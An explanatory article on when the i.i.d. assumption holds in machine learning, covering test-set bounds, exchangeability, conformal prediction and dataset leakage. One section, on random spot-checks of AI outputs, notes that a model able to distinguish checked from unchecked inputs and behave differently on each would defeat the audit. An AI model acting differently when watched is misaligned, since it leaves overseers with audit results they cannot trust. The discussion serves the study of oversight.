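# Independence assumptions in learning from data: when i.i.d. sampling fails and what weaker conditions suffice

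## What does the i.i.d. assumption say, and what does it guarantee?

In statistics and machine learning, observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same probability distribution and none carries information about the others. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d., even if the die is loaded, because every roll has the same odds and no outcome changes the odds of the next roll. The joint distribution of i.i.d. observations is a product of copies of a single distribution, written $P \otimes P \otimes \dots \otimes P$ in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020), so the probability of a whole sample is the product of the probabilities of its members. Most guarantees about the error of a learned predictor are derived from this product form.

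### Predicting from examples

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate the task with mangoes on a market stall. A buyer has tasted some mangoes and noted each one's colour and softness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether it was good. The buyer wants a rule, called a predictor, that predicts whether an untasted mango is good from its colour and softness. Each pair of colour and softness values is a point in a square, so a predictor marks off part of the square as "good".

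A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but some mistakes are worse than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house (3,000,000 Danish kroner) and a false alarm costs a visit from the fire brigade (2,000). The population risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh observation from the distribution of interest, and its empirical risk is its average loss on a given finite set of observations:

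$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right], \qquad \hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(X_i),Y_i).$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the empirical risk and the population risk are both error rates. We can compute the empirical risk by counting mistakes on the sample, but we can't compute the population risk because $P$ is unknown. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) emphasise in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the theory makes no assumption about what $P$ looks like. The difference between the two risks is the generalisation gap, and an error bound is an upper limit on this gap.

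Practitioners usually fit models on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and estimate the chosen model's error on a test set. Suppose the predictor takes a majority vote among the $K$ tasted mangoes most similar to the new one. The training set supplies the tasted mangoes, the validation set is used to choose $K$, and the test set gives the error to report. Training error would be no use for choosing $K$, because it is always zero when $K=1$, since each training mango is most similar to itself. Lehrmann and Schmidt (2022), in *Fundamentals of Learning*, compare training error to a student's mark on a practice exam and test error to the mark on the real one. The test set is supposed to represent the deployment data, meaning the inputs the predictor receives in use.

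A predictor learned from old data can work on new data only if something connects the two. Lehrmann and Schmidt imagine an adversary who makes the test data by flipping every label in the training data, so that a predictor with a perfect training score gets everything wrong. The i.i.d. assumption rules out this adversary. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, the philosophers' name for the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

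### Independence and identical distribution do different jobs

Suppose a mango-grading app errs on 5% of photographs taken in sunlight and 25% of those taken at dusk. Its test set holds 5,000 of each, and every photograph was taken separately and shows a different mango. The observations are then independent but not identically distributed. The test error will be very near 15% and would vary little across test sets built the same way, but someone who shops only at dusk should expect an error rate of 25%.

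Now suppose that the app errs on 10% of photographs overall, and that the test set consists of one randomly chosen photograph copied 10,000 times. The entries are identically distributed, since each one, taken alone, is a random draw from the right distribution, but they are completely dependent. The test error is 0% with probability 90% and 100% otherwise, so it is never close to 10%, however many copies are added. Seldin includes an exercise that asks for a sequence like this, made up of 0-or-1 observations whose average always differs from its expected value by at least a half. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and copy the result.

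Independence keeps a fixed predictor's average error on a large sample close to its expected value, and identical distribution makes that value equal to the expected error on new data. The standard proof of an error bound uses these two assumptions in separate steps.

### Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor

The inequality comes from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963). Take a predictor $f$ that somebody settled on without looking at the $n$ test points, and a loss between 0 and 1. If the points are i.i.d., then for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$

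$$\Pr\left(\left|\hat R(f) - R(f)\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To prove it, write $Z_i$ for the loss on the $i$-th point and pick a number $\lambda > 0$. The average loss exceeds $R(f)$ by $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum_i (Z_i - R(f))}$ reaches $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a level $t$ with probability at most its mean divided by $t$) then bounds the probability by the mean of that exponential divided by $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and here independence enters:

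$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda (Z_i - R(f))}\right] = \prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (Z_i - R(f))}\right].$$

The mean of a product equals the product of the means when the factors are independent, but generally not otherwise. Each factor on the right is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ because the losses lie between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ minimizes the bound, giving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Including deviations in the other direction, by the same argument, doubles the bound.

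With the copied photograph, all $n$ factors are the same random quantity, so the expectation of their product does not split into a product of expectations. The best bound the argument can give is $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2}$, which does not depend on $n$ because the test set holds only one distinct observation.

These steps don't require the points to be identically distributed. If the points come from different distributions, the inequality still holds, with the average of their separate expected losses in place of $R(f)$. In the app example, this average is 15%. We need identical distribution only to interpret the average as the risk on deployment data. Seldin's example of where this interpretation fails is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and used on Twitter.

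For a chosen failure probability $\delta$, the margin is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 test points and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured error of 8% puts the population risk between 6.6% and 9.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many test points. The 95% refers to the draw of the test set, so the probability of drawing one whose measured error differs from the population risk by more than the margin is at most 5%. The inequality is conservative because it uses only the range of the losses. For an error rate near 8%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about half a percentage point.

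### A hundred models on one test set

If a team scores 100 models on the same 10,000 points and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Lehrmann and Schmidt illustrate this with a multiple-choice test of ten questions, each with four options. A student who guesses scores 25% on average. The best of 10 guessing students scores about 47% on average, and the best of 1,000 about 73%. Luck matters less on a longer test. With 100 questions, the best of 1,000 guessing students averages about 40%.

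The remedy is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each of $M$ models a failure probability of $\delta/M$, and the chance that any of the $M$ scores misses by more than the margin is at most $\delta$. The margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which for 100 models is about 2.0 percentage points. It holds for all 100 at once and therefore for whichever one the team picks. The price grows only with the logarithm of $M$: a million models would need about 3.0 points. It makes no difference whether the models resemble one another, since the union bound holds for events that are dependent in any way at all. But somebody must have fixed the list of models before seeing any score.

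### Why training error needs a further argument

A fitted model is never fixed in advance in this sense, because it depends on the training data. Its losses on those data are therefore not independent draws with mean $R(f)$, even when the data are i.i.d. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports an image-recognition network with more than 1.6 million adjustable parameters, trained on 50,000 pictures. The network made no mistakes on the training pictures but was wrong on 11% to 14% of the test pictures, depending on the training method.

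Seldin gives a more extreme example, in which a learner predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample contains $n$ draws from them, and the learner may choose any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, but it has only a 50% chance of being right about each student outside the sample. At least half the students are outside it, so the expected error is at least 25%. The union bound allows for this gap between sample error and expected error, because with $2^{2n}$ possible assignments its margin stays above 0.8 however large $n$ becomes.

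A class of predictors has uniform convergence if, for a large enough sample, with high probability the empirical risk lies within $\varepsilon$ of the population risk for every predictor in the class simultaneously. This solves the problem because the guarantee covers whichever predictor the fitting procedure returns. The union bound is enough to prove uniform convergence for a finite class. The class of all straight lines across the mango square is infinite, so its size must be measured by something other than the number of predictors.

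One such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is three, because lines can split any three points not in a row in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen. A class of yes-or-no predictors has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite, a result that *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents as the fundamental theorem of the field.

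The proof that finite VC dimension suffices uses i.i.d. sampling in a second way. It introduces an imaginary "ghost" sample of another $n$ points and compares the empirical risks on the two samples, which avoids the unobservable population risk. Because the points are i.i.d., drawing two samples of $n$ is equivalent to drawing $2n$ points and splitting them at random. Even an infinite class produces only finitely many labellings of $2n$ given points, so the union bound applies again. The resulting bound is loose. For straight lines and 10,000 training mangoes, Seldin's version allows the population risk to exceed the training error by about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with a one-sided margin of 1.2 for a fixed predictor.

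Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus 1, to each observation, find the predictor whose losses line up best with the signs, and average over signs and samples:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, \ell(f(X_i),Y_i)\right].$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class then satisfies $R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\mathfrak{R}_n + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a bound of this kind and a slightly looser version that can be computed from the sample alone. At least for bounded losses, this approach does not overestimate the largest gap between $R(f)$ and $\hat R(f)$ over the class by much. According to *Deep learning* (2021), that gap stays close to its expected value, which is itself close to the Rademacher complexity.

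Modern neural networks belong to classes so large that the classical bounds become vacuous, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. Why these networks predict well anyway is still disputed, but the dispute is not about the i.i.d. assumption. A test set avoids the problem, because Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor has no term for the size of the model. If the test points are i.i.d., a network with a billion parameters gets the same 1.4-point margin of error as a straight line.

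### Three weaker properties

A sequence is stationary when its joint distributions stay the same if the whole sequence is shifted in time. For example, a town's daily weather is stationary if each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, and rain and sun are equally likely on the first recorded day. Every pair of consecutive days then has the same joint distribution, even though neighbouring days are strongly dependent.

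Exchangeability is a stronger condition. It requires the joint distribution to stay the same however the observations are reordered. The town's weather fails it, because rain, rain, sun, sun is 81 times as likely as rain, sun, rain, sun. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck satisfy it. They are dependent, since a king on the first card makes a king on the second less likely, but every order of the same cards has the same probability. Hoeffding's inequality holds for these cards with the same bound, as Hoeffding showed for sampling without replacement. If the cards dealt so far are higher than the deck's average, the remaining cards are lower than it, so later draws tend to bring the sample average back toward the deck's.

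Exchangeability alone does not make averages reliable, however. The photograph copied 10,000 times is exchangeable, and stationary too.

Observations are conditionally independent if they are independent once some further fact is given. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and someone picks one blindly and flips it repeatedly. The flips are i.i.d. given the coin, but they are dependent for anyone who doesn't know which coin was picked, because a run of heads is evidence for the first coin. The proportion of heads settles at 0.9 or 0.1, even though each flip's overall probability of heads is 0.5. Patients from a single randomly chosen hospital can be dependent in the same way, and a test score then estimates the error at that hospital. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the observations in every infinite exchangeable sequence are i.i.d. given some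 hidden fact.

### Four ways to fail

In practice, data break the i.i.d. assumption when observations depend on earlier ones, when their distribution drifts, when the learner selects which examples it sees, or when a test set is reused.

Lehrmann and Schmidt's running example, a food diary used to predict sickness, has the first two problems. Whether a person is sick today may depend on what they ate yesterday, which is dependence in time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention another common source of dependence, training examples cut from overlapping windows of one long recording. A bound can still hold for such data if the dependence fades as the gap between observations grows, a condition called mixing. The diarist's eating habits may also change over the years. This is drift, and it means that old entries come from a different distribution than the data the predictor will be used on.

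Selection by the learner occurs when the learner or the people running it influence which observations appear. Testing a chemical compound as a drug is expensive, so chemists label only compounds they have picked by hand, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider a heavy violation of independent sampling. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples to have labeled. A predictor in use can also alter its own future data. In Seldin's example, operators reroute traffic because a predictor forecasts congestion on a network link, and the forecast then stops being true.

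Reusing a test set can make its scores unreliable even when every observation in it is an independent draw from the right distribution. Research groups try their methods on one public dataset, compare scores, and publish the best. If they also use old scores to design new models, which is called adaptive reuse, the list of models is not fixed in advance, so the 2.0-point margin for a hundred models no longer applies.

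## Which data must be independent of which for a test score to be trusted?

For a test score to be trusted, the test points must not have influenced the model, and they must represent the deployment data. For now, the second condition means that they are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. The training data can be dependent, biased or hand-picked. These requirements are much weaker than the usual textbook assumption that the training, test and deployment data are all i.i.d.

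### Conditioning on the trained model

Let $D$ stand for everything that shaped the model, including the training set, the validation set and any random numbers the fitting procedure used. Suppose that the $n$ test points are i.i.d. draws from the deployment distribution $P$, and that they are independent of $D$. Now suppose we learn that $D$ took the particular value $d$. The trained model is then one particular predictor $f_d$, as fixed as a rule that somebody wrote down before the test points existed. The test points are still i.i.d. draws from $P$, because learning the value of something independent of them doesn't change their distribution. Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor therefore applies to $f_d$:

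$$\Pr\left(\left|\hat R(f_d) - R(f_d)\right| \ge \varepsilon \,\middle|\, D = d\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $d$, so averaging over the possible values of $D$ leaves it unchanged. The bound therefore holds for the trained model, whatever the distribution of $D$.

Suppose a developer trains the mango-grading app on 300 consecutive frames from a video of a single mango, filmed at dusk. The frames are nearly identical and contain little information about other mangoes. The developer then tests the app on 10,000 photographs drawn at random from those that shoppers send in, and it gets 45% of them wrong. That score is accurate even though the app is poor. With 95% confidence, the population risk lies within 1.4 percentage points of 45%, and the margin would be the same for an app trained on a million varied photographs. If the developer had also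 flipped every training label, the app might have been even worse, and the test would have detected that.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, presents the test-set bound as a game in which a Learner tries to convince a Verifier that learning has taken place. The Learner only has to commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. The Verifier then draws those examples and computes the bound. The bound still assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the theory.

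In Langford's example, a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 test days. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and an exact binomial calculation narrows this to between 30% and 47%. Both intervals assume that the test days are independent, but weather on one day resembles weather on the next, so Langford regards independence as a reasonable approximation only for well-separated days. This restriction applies only to the test days, so the forecaster could have learned from consecutive days in one wet November without making the intervals wrong.

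The drawback of holding out test points is that the model can't learn from them. Langford notes that for some problems, adding the test examples to the training set would have cut the true error from 50% to zero.

A test can also meet the first requirement and still give a misleading score. If the developer photographs all the training and test mangoes at one randomly chosen orchard, no test photograph has influenced the app, but the score measures only the error at that orchard, as with the patients from a single hospital. The exact requirement is that, conditional on the trained model, the test points must be independent draws from the deployment distribution.

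### An argument about random checks

AI safety researchers argued over this point in 2020. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2020) had proposed a way to get forecasts about inputs that differ from the training data. People would make forecasts for randomly chosen inputs from the new set, guided by assumptions that a machine-learning system had extracted from the old data. Developers would train a model to imitate these forecasts and then use it on the rest of the new set. The people would generalise from the old data to the new, so the model would only have to generalise within the new set.

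Evan Hubinger replied in *Learning the prior and generalization* that "i.i.d." was the wrong name for the advantage here. He preferred "verifiability", meaning that somebody can check any of the model's answers against the answer a person would have given. Developers who check randomly chosen answers get a representative sample of the model's average behavior, even on inputs quite unlike its training data.

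A commenter asked how this differed from evaluating a model on a validation set. The commenter argued that choosing at random which deployment inputs to check splits the deployment data into two i.i.d. parts, so the guarantee follows from the ordinary i.i.d. theorem. The commenter accepted that the training data could come from anywhere, but saw no need for new jargon. Hubinger conceded most of this and agreed that the guarantee depends on whether the *validation and deployment* data are i.i.d. They also agreed that a model trained on similar data will tend to score well, which is a matter of capability, whereas safety depends on the checked data resembling the deployment data.

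The commenter was right about the mathematics, since the conditioning argument above is the i.i.d. theorem applied to the test points alone. Hubinger's emphasis still has some practical value, because a developer can carry out a random draw but can only hope that the data they were given are i.i.d.

Hubinger and the commenter did not settle what should count as a check. Hubinger wanted to include cases where the model's justification convinces the checker, even if no one works out the right answer separately. The commenter objected that this treats whatever convinces a person as true. The objection matters because the sampling argument assumes the checker's verdicts are correct. If checkers overlook half of all failures, the bound covers only the failures they would have noticed.

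Neither of them thought random checks were enough for safety. Hubinger wrote that worst-case guarantees were still needed, and a bound on the average failure rate does not limit how bad a single failure can be. The argument also fails if the model can distinguish checked inputs from unchecked ones and behaves differently on the two.

### Checking 500 outputs out of 10,000

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs. An auditor checks 500 of them, chosen at random, and finds no failures. How many failures could the full 10,000 contain?

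Write $N$ for the number of outputs, $K$ for the unknown number of failures and $n$ for the number of checks. The first check misses every failure with probability $(N-K)/N$. If it does, there are $N-1$ outputs left, of which $N-K-1$ are sound, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives

$$\Pr(\text{no failure found}) = \frac{N-K}{N}\cdot\frac{N-K-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-K-n+1}{N-n+1} \le \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^n \le e^{-nK/N}.$$

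The first inequality holds because each sound output the auditor removes leaves the failures more concentrated among the rest, so each fraction is no larger than the one before it. The last expression equals $\delta$ when the failure rate $K/N$ is $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, which is about 0.6% for $\delta = 0.05$ and 500 checks. If the failure rate were at least that high, the auditor would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures, so at 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.6%. The exact product gives an upper limit of 58 failures among the 10,000 outputs.

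Langford derives the same formula for independent draws. When the true failure rate is near zero, the observed rate varies little by chance, so the formula gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, which would only put the failure rate below 5.5%. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the average plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. With no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so this method would report a failure rate of 0% with no margin of error. A single failure among the 500 would have raised the formula's limit to about 0.9%.

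The calculation does not depend on where the 10,000 outputs came from. They could be answers to one user's nearly identical questions, or to questions that changed completely halfway through the list. The list is fixed before the auditor starts, so the only randomness is in the auditor's draw. This is called sampling without replacement from a finite population. The draws depend on one another because no output can be drawn twice, which makes the sample more informative than the same number of independent draws.

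In exchange, the conclusion applies only to those 10,000 outputs. It doesn't cover next month's outputs unless something connects them to these. If exactly one of the 10,000 is disastrous, the auditor has a 5% chance of finding it, and would need to check 9,500 outputs to raise that chance to 95%.

### Exchangeability instead of a draw

Often nobody can draw the test points from the deployment data because those data don't exist yet. In that case, the assumption that the test and deployment points are exchangeable can replace an auditor's random draw.

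Suppose that, given the trained model, its losses on $n$ test points and $m$ deployment points form an exchangeable sequence. Then, given the $n+m$ loss values but not their order, every order is equally likely. The $n$ test losses are therefore a random draw without replacement from all $n+m$ losses, and Hoeffding's inequality covers such draws, as the previous section noted. With 10,000 test points and 90,000 deployment points, the test score lies within 1.4 percentage points of the average loss over all 100,000, at 95% confidence, and hence within about 1.5 points of the average over the 90,000.

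The 10,000 copies of one photograph gave a useless score, even though they were exchangeable with each other, because they were not exchangeable with the fresh photographs the app would see. Swapping a copy with a fresh photograph changes the joint distribution of the test and deployment data. If the app were instead going to see more copies of the same photograph, the test and deployment data together would be exchangeable, and the score would be exactly right.

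### Conformal prediction

Exchangeability also gives a guarantee for a single future case. Conformal prediction, pioneered by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) traces both this method and the older rank tests to the same consequence of exchangeability for the ranks of the observations.

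Suppose the mango app now predicts a mango's weight from its photograph. The developer weighs $n = 99$ new mangoes, called the calibration set, and wants an interval that contains the weight of the next mango with probability at least 90%. Write $\alpha = 0.1$ for the permitted failure probability. The score $s_i$ of mango $i$ is the size of the app's error on it, in grams. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the $k$-th smallest, where

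$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = 90,$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat q$ and suppose it is 40 grams. For the next mango, the app reports its prediction plus or minus 40 grams.

The proof that this works has four steps.

1. The 99 calibration mangoes and the next one are exchangeable by assumption. The app is already fixed, so computing a score means applying the same function to every mango, and the 100 scores are exchangeable too.
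2. Rank the 100 scores from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random. Since every order is equally likely, the new mango's score is as likely to have any one rank as any other, so it has each rank from 1 to 100 with probability 1/100.
3. If the new score has rank 90 or lower, then at most 89 calibration scores come before it. The 90th smallest calibration score is therefore at least as large as the new score, which means that $s_{n+1} \le \hat q$.
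4. The new mango's weight lies inside the interval exactly when $s_{n+1} \le \hat q$. So

$$\Pr\left(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\right) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the interval for the new photograph $X_{n+1}$ and $Y_{n+1}$ is the true weight.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that ties can only raise the coverage, by at most the size of the tied group divided by $n+1$. The same argument works for categories instead of weights. In *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), the score measures how well a label fits, the prediction set leaves out the labels that fit worst, and the proof counts ranks from the other end.

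As with the test score, the guarantee holds however bad the app is. A bad app makes large errors on the calibration mangoes, so its intervals are wide, but they still contain the true weight 90% of the time. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) accordingly states the main assumption as exchangeability of the calibration and test points, with no mention of the training set.

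*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version of the method, called full conformal prediction, that does need exchangeable training data. For every candidate weight, the developer adds the new mango to the training set with that weight and computes scores for the whole enlarged set. The candidate stays in the interval if the new mango's score isn't too large compared with the others. This uses every mango for both fitting and calibration, with none set aside, so the training mangoes have to be exchangeable with the new one.

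The guarantee still holds for very small samples, but it becomes uninformative. With eight calibration mangoes, $k$ would be 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to return every possible weight. At 90% coverage, it needs at least nine mangoes to rule out any weights.

### What 90% coverage leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* defines the 90% as an average over both the draw of the whole dataset and the draw of the new point.

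The 90% coverage is partly an average over calibration sets, so a developer who happens to pick 99 mangoes that are unusually easy to predict will get intervals that are too narrow, and will keep using them. If the mangoes are i.i.d. and there are no ties, the long-run coverage from one calibration set of 99 typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

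Coverage is also averaged over cases. Suppose half of all photographs are taken in sunlight and half at dusk. Intervals that contain the true weight 99% of the time in sunlight and 81% of the time at dusk have 90% coverage overall, but that figure overstates their reliability for someone who shops at dusk. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls the overall figure marginal coverage and distinguishes it from conditional coverage, which would have to reach 90% for each input. Conformal methods achieve marginal coverage. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage unless it uses degenerate prediction sets, such as ones so wide that they rule nothing out. This is because, when inputs vary finely, the calibration set will almost never contain the exact input in question, and the answer there could be anything.

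A developer who cares about a few known groups can get a coverage guarantee for each by calibrating separately on each. With 99 mangoes photographed at dusk, the rank argument gives 90% coverage at dusk, provided the next dusk mango is exchangeable with those 99. The rank argument can't guarantee coverage for every possible group at once.

All of this depends on the new point being exchangeable with the calibration points. If it isn't, the basic guarantee may not hold. There are versions of the method for data that drift, and tests that can detect a failure of exchangeability.

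### When dependent training data still produce a good model

The test score is accurate whatever the training data are like, but developers also want it to be good. Some kinds of dependence in the training data lower the score only slightly.

Daniil Ryabko (2004), in *Online Learning of Conditionally I.I.D. Data*, starts with the example of recognizing handwritten letters. Letters in a text are strongly dependent. For example, a "u" nearly always follows a "q". One could shuffle the letters before training and then apply methods designed for i.i.d. data, but Ryabko points out that with almost any popular method, skipping the shuffle would hardly change the result. The method has to learn which shapes go with which letters, and the order of the letters doesn't affect that.

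Ryabko (2006), in *Pattern Recognition for Conditionally Independent Data*, turns this into a theorem. Let $X_n$ be the $n$-th object (an image of a letter) and $Y_n$ its label (the letter it shows). For every set $A$ of possible objects, the condition is

$$\Pr(X_n \in A \mid Y_n, X_1, Y_1, \dots, X_{n-1}, Y_{n-1}) = \Pr(X_n \in A \mid Y_n),$$

and the right-hand side must be the same at every position $n$. In other words, once we know that a letter is an "a", the earlier images tell us nothing more about what it will look like, and an "a" looks the same on average at the end of the text as at the beginning. The labels themselves can come in nearly any order, random or not. They only have to keep turning up, with each label's share of the data staying above some minimum $\delta$. Ryabko also assumes that each object has exactly one correct label.

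Typewritten text satisfies the condition exactly. Printed text sometimes breaks it, because printers join some pairs of letters, such as "ff", into one shape. In handwriting, the shape of a letter depends on its neighbours, so the condition holds only roughly. Ryabko still considers it more realistic than the i.i.d. assumption.

An algorithm keeps its error bounds under this condition if it has a property that Ryabko calls tolerance to data. Removing a small part of a typical large dataset, and putting the rest in any order, must not change the algorithm's error probability much. "Small" here means up to $\kappa_n = \sqrt{n \log n}$ examples, which is about 300 out of 10,000. For two labels the theorem reads

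$$\Pr(\mathrm{err}_n > \varepsilon) \le \frac{\alpha_n}{C_n}\left[\nabla_\delta\!\left(n+\kappa_n, \tfrac{\delta\varepsilon}{2}\right) + \Delta_\delta\!\left(n+\kappa_n, \tfrac{\delta\varepsilon}{2}\right)\right] + (1 - C_n).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_n$ is the probability that the predictor, after $n$ examples, gets the next one wrong. $C_n$ is the probability that each label has made up at least a share $\delta$ of the examples so far, and $\alpha_n = 1/(1-1/\sqrt{n})$ is close to 1. The term $\nabla_\delta$ is the probability, on i.i.d. data, that the error exceeds the level in the brackets, and $\Delta_\delta$ is the probability that removing and reordering examples changes the error by more than that level. Both $\nabla_\delta$ and $\Delta_\delta$ are worst cases over label shares between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

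The argument starts by fixing the sequence of labels. The objects are then independent draws, each from the distribution for its label. I.i.d. data with the same labels in the same order would have the same distribution. An i.i.d. bound averages over all label sequences, so it doesn't apply to any particular one. But typical sequences with similar label shares differ only in their order and in a few of their labels, and neither difference matters much to a tolerant algorithm. So if the algorithm does well on average over these sequences, it does well on each of them.

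The factor $\delta$ makes the bound weaker than in the i.i.d. case. A label that makes up 10% of the data can have a 50% error rate and add only 5 points to the overall error. In Ryabko's setting, that label could come next and keep coming for a long time, so the bound has to control the error on each label separately. With $\delta = 0.1$, keeping the error below 5% requires i.i.d. bounds at a level of 0.25%.

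Ryabko proves that three kinds of algorithm meet the requirement. The first, the nearest-neighbour rule, gives a new object the label of the most similar old one. The second divides the space of objects into cells and takes a majority vote in each. For these two, the error still goes to zero as the data grow, as with i.i.d. data, but the result doesn't give a rate. The third picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from a class of finite VC dimension, and its error has a bound for finite samples. When the class contains a perfect predictor, the i.i.d. bound shrinks like $e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$ and Ryabko's like $e^{-n\delta\varepsilon/16}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, it takes 80 times as many examples to make the two exponents equal. This factor compares only what can be proved, and actual performance may suffer much less.

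Neither tolerance nor the minimum share can simply be dropped. Ryabko constructs a predictor that gives the wrong answer whenever the two labels have occurred almost equally often. On i.i.d. data, such near-ties become rare as the sample grows, so the predictor does well. When the labels strictly alternate (0, 1, 0, 1), their counts are always nearly tied, so the predictor is always wrong. In another construction, one label becomes ever rarer but never disappears, and the nearest-neighbour rule keeps making mistakes on it.

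### A clinic in winter and summer

One of Ryabko's examples is a clinic that diagnoses a disease from symptoms. Because of epidemics, ill patients arrive in waves, so the sequence of patients is not i.i.d. But if the symptoms of ill patients are much the same in a wave as outside one, a nearest-neighbour rule can learn from the clinic's records in the order the patients came.

Even when Ryabko's condition holds throughout, a test score from one season can be wrong for another. Suppose the trained rule is wrong about 4% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones, and that 60% of patients are ill in winter but only 5% in summer. Its error rate is then 3.2% in winter and 2.1% in summer. A winter test set therefore overstates the summer error rate, because a larger share of winter patients are ill.

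The clinic can avoid this problem by reporting separate error rates for ill and healthy patients. Given the labels, the patients in each group are i.i.d. draws from that group's distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group separately. With 500 ill patients in the test set, the margin on their error rate is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The overall error rate in any season is a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't exceed the larger one, whatever the share of ill patients.

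This would fail in two cases. If a family comes in together with the same infection, their symptoms may be more alike than those of unrelated patients, so the clinic has fewer independent cases than it thinks. If a new strain of the disease causes different symptoms, the old error rate for ill patients no longer applies, no matter how many of them the clinic tested.

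## Do images, video and a lifetime of experience satisfy the assumption?

Photographs gathered for a dataset come close to satisfying the i.i.d. assumption, although duplicates and clusters make some of them dependent. Video violates independence much more severely, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A lifetime of visual experience is neither independent nor identically distributed, since each moment depends on the one before and what a person sees changes with age and place.

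### Photographs

ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its makers gathered more than a million training photographs from the web, then repeated the procedure up to three years later to get 50,000 validation photographs. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found that for some categories the second round had produced different kinds of pictures. The "canoe" category shows mostly canoes in the training set, along with many kayaks and other boats, but only kayaks in the validation set. The training and validation photographs are therefore not identically distributed, even if the collectors found every photograph independently.

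In the "planetarium" category, 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the set covers at most 17 buildings. A model that could recognize only that building would still score 68% on the category. The training photographs show a much broader range of planetariums, so the two sets are very unlikely to be independent draws from one distribution. The validation set alone would not be enough to conclude this, because independent draws could produce it if that building made up two thirds of all planetarium photographs on the web.

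Many pictures also appear on the web more than once, so copies of the same picture can end up in both the training and test sets of a collection. According to *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), 3.3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small images, have near-duplicates in its training set, as do 10% of those in the related CIFAR-100.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for copies in 20 subsets of seven image datasets. They used a trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists match and about 0 when they are unrelated. They counted two images as identical above 0.98 and as near-identical between 0.95 and 0.98. In every dataset whose training and test parts they compared, some images appeared in both. Identical copies usually made up less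 than 3% of the test images and near-identical ones up to 7%, with a combined maximum of 10%. The true figures are probably higher, because with these strict thresholds the researchers detected only 16% of the copies they had deliberately cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered.

When a test image has a copy in the training set, the model has in effect been trained on that image, which usually inflates the test score. Copies within the test set instead leave it with fewer distinct observations than images.

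### Video

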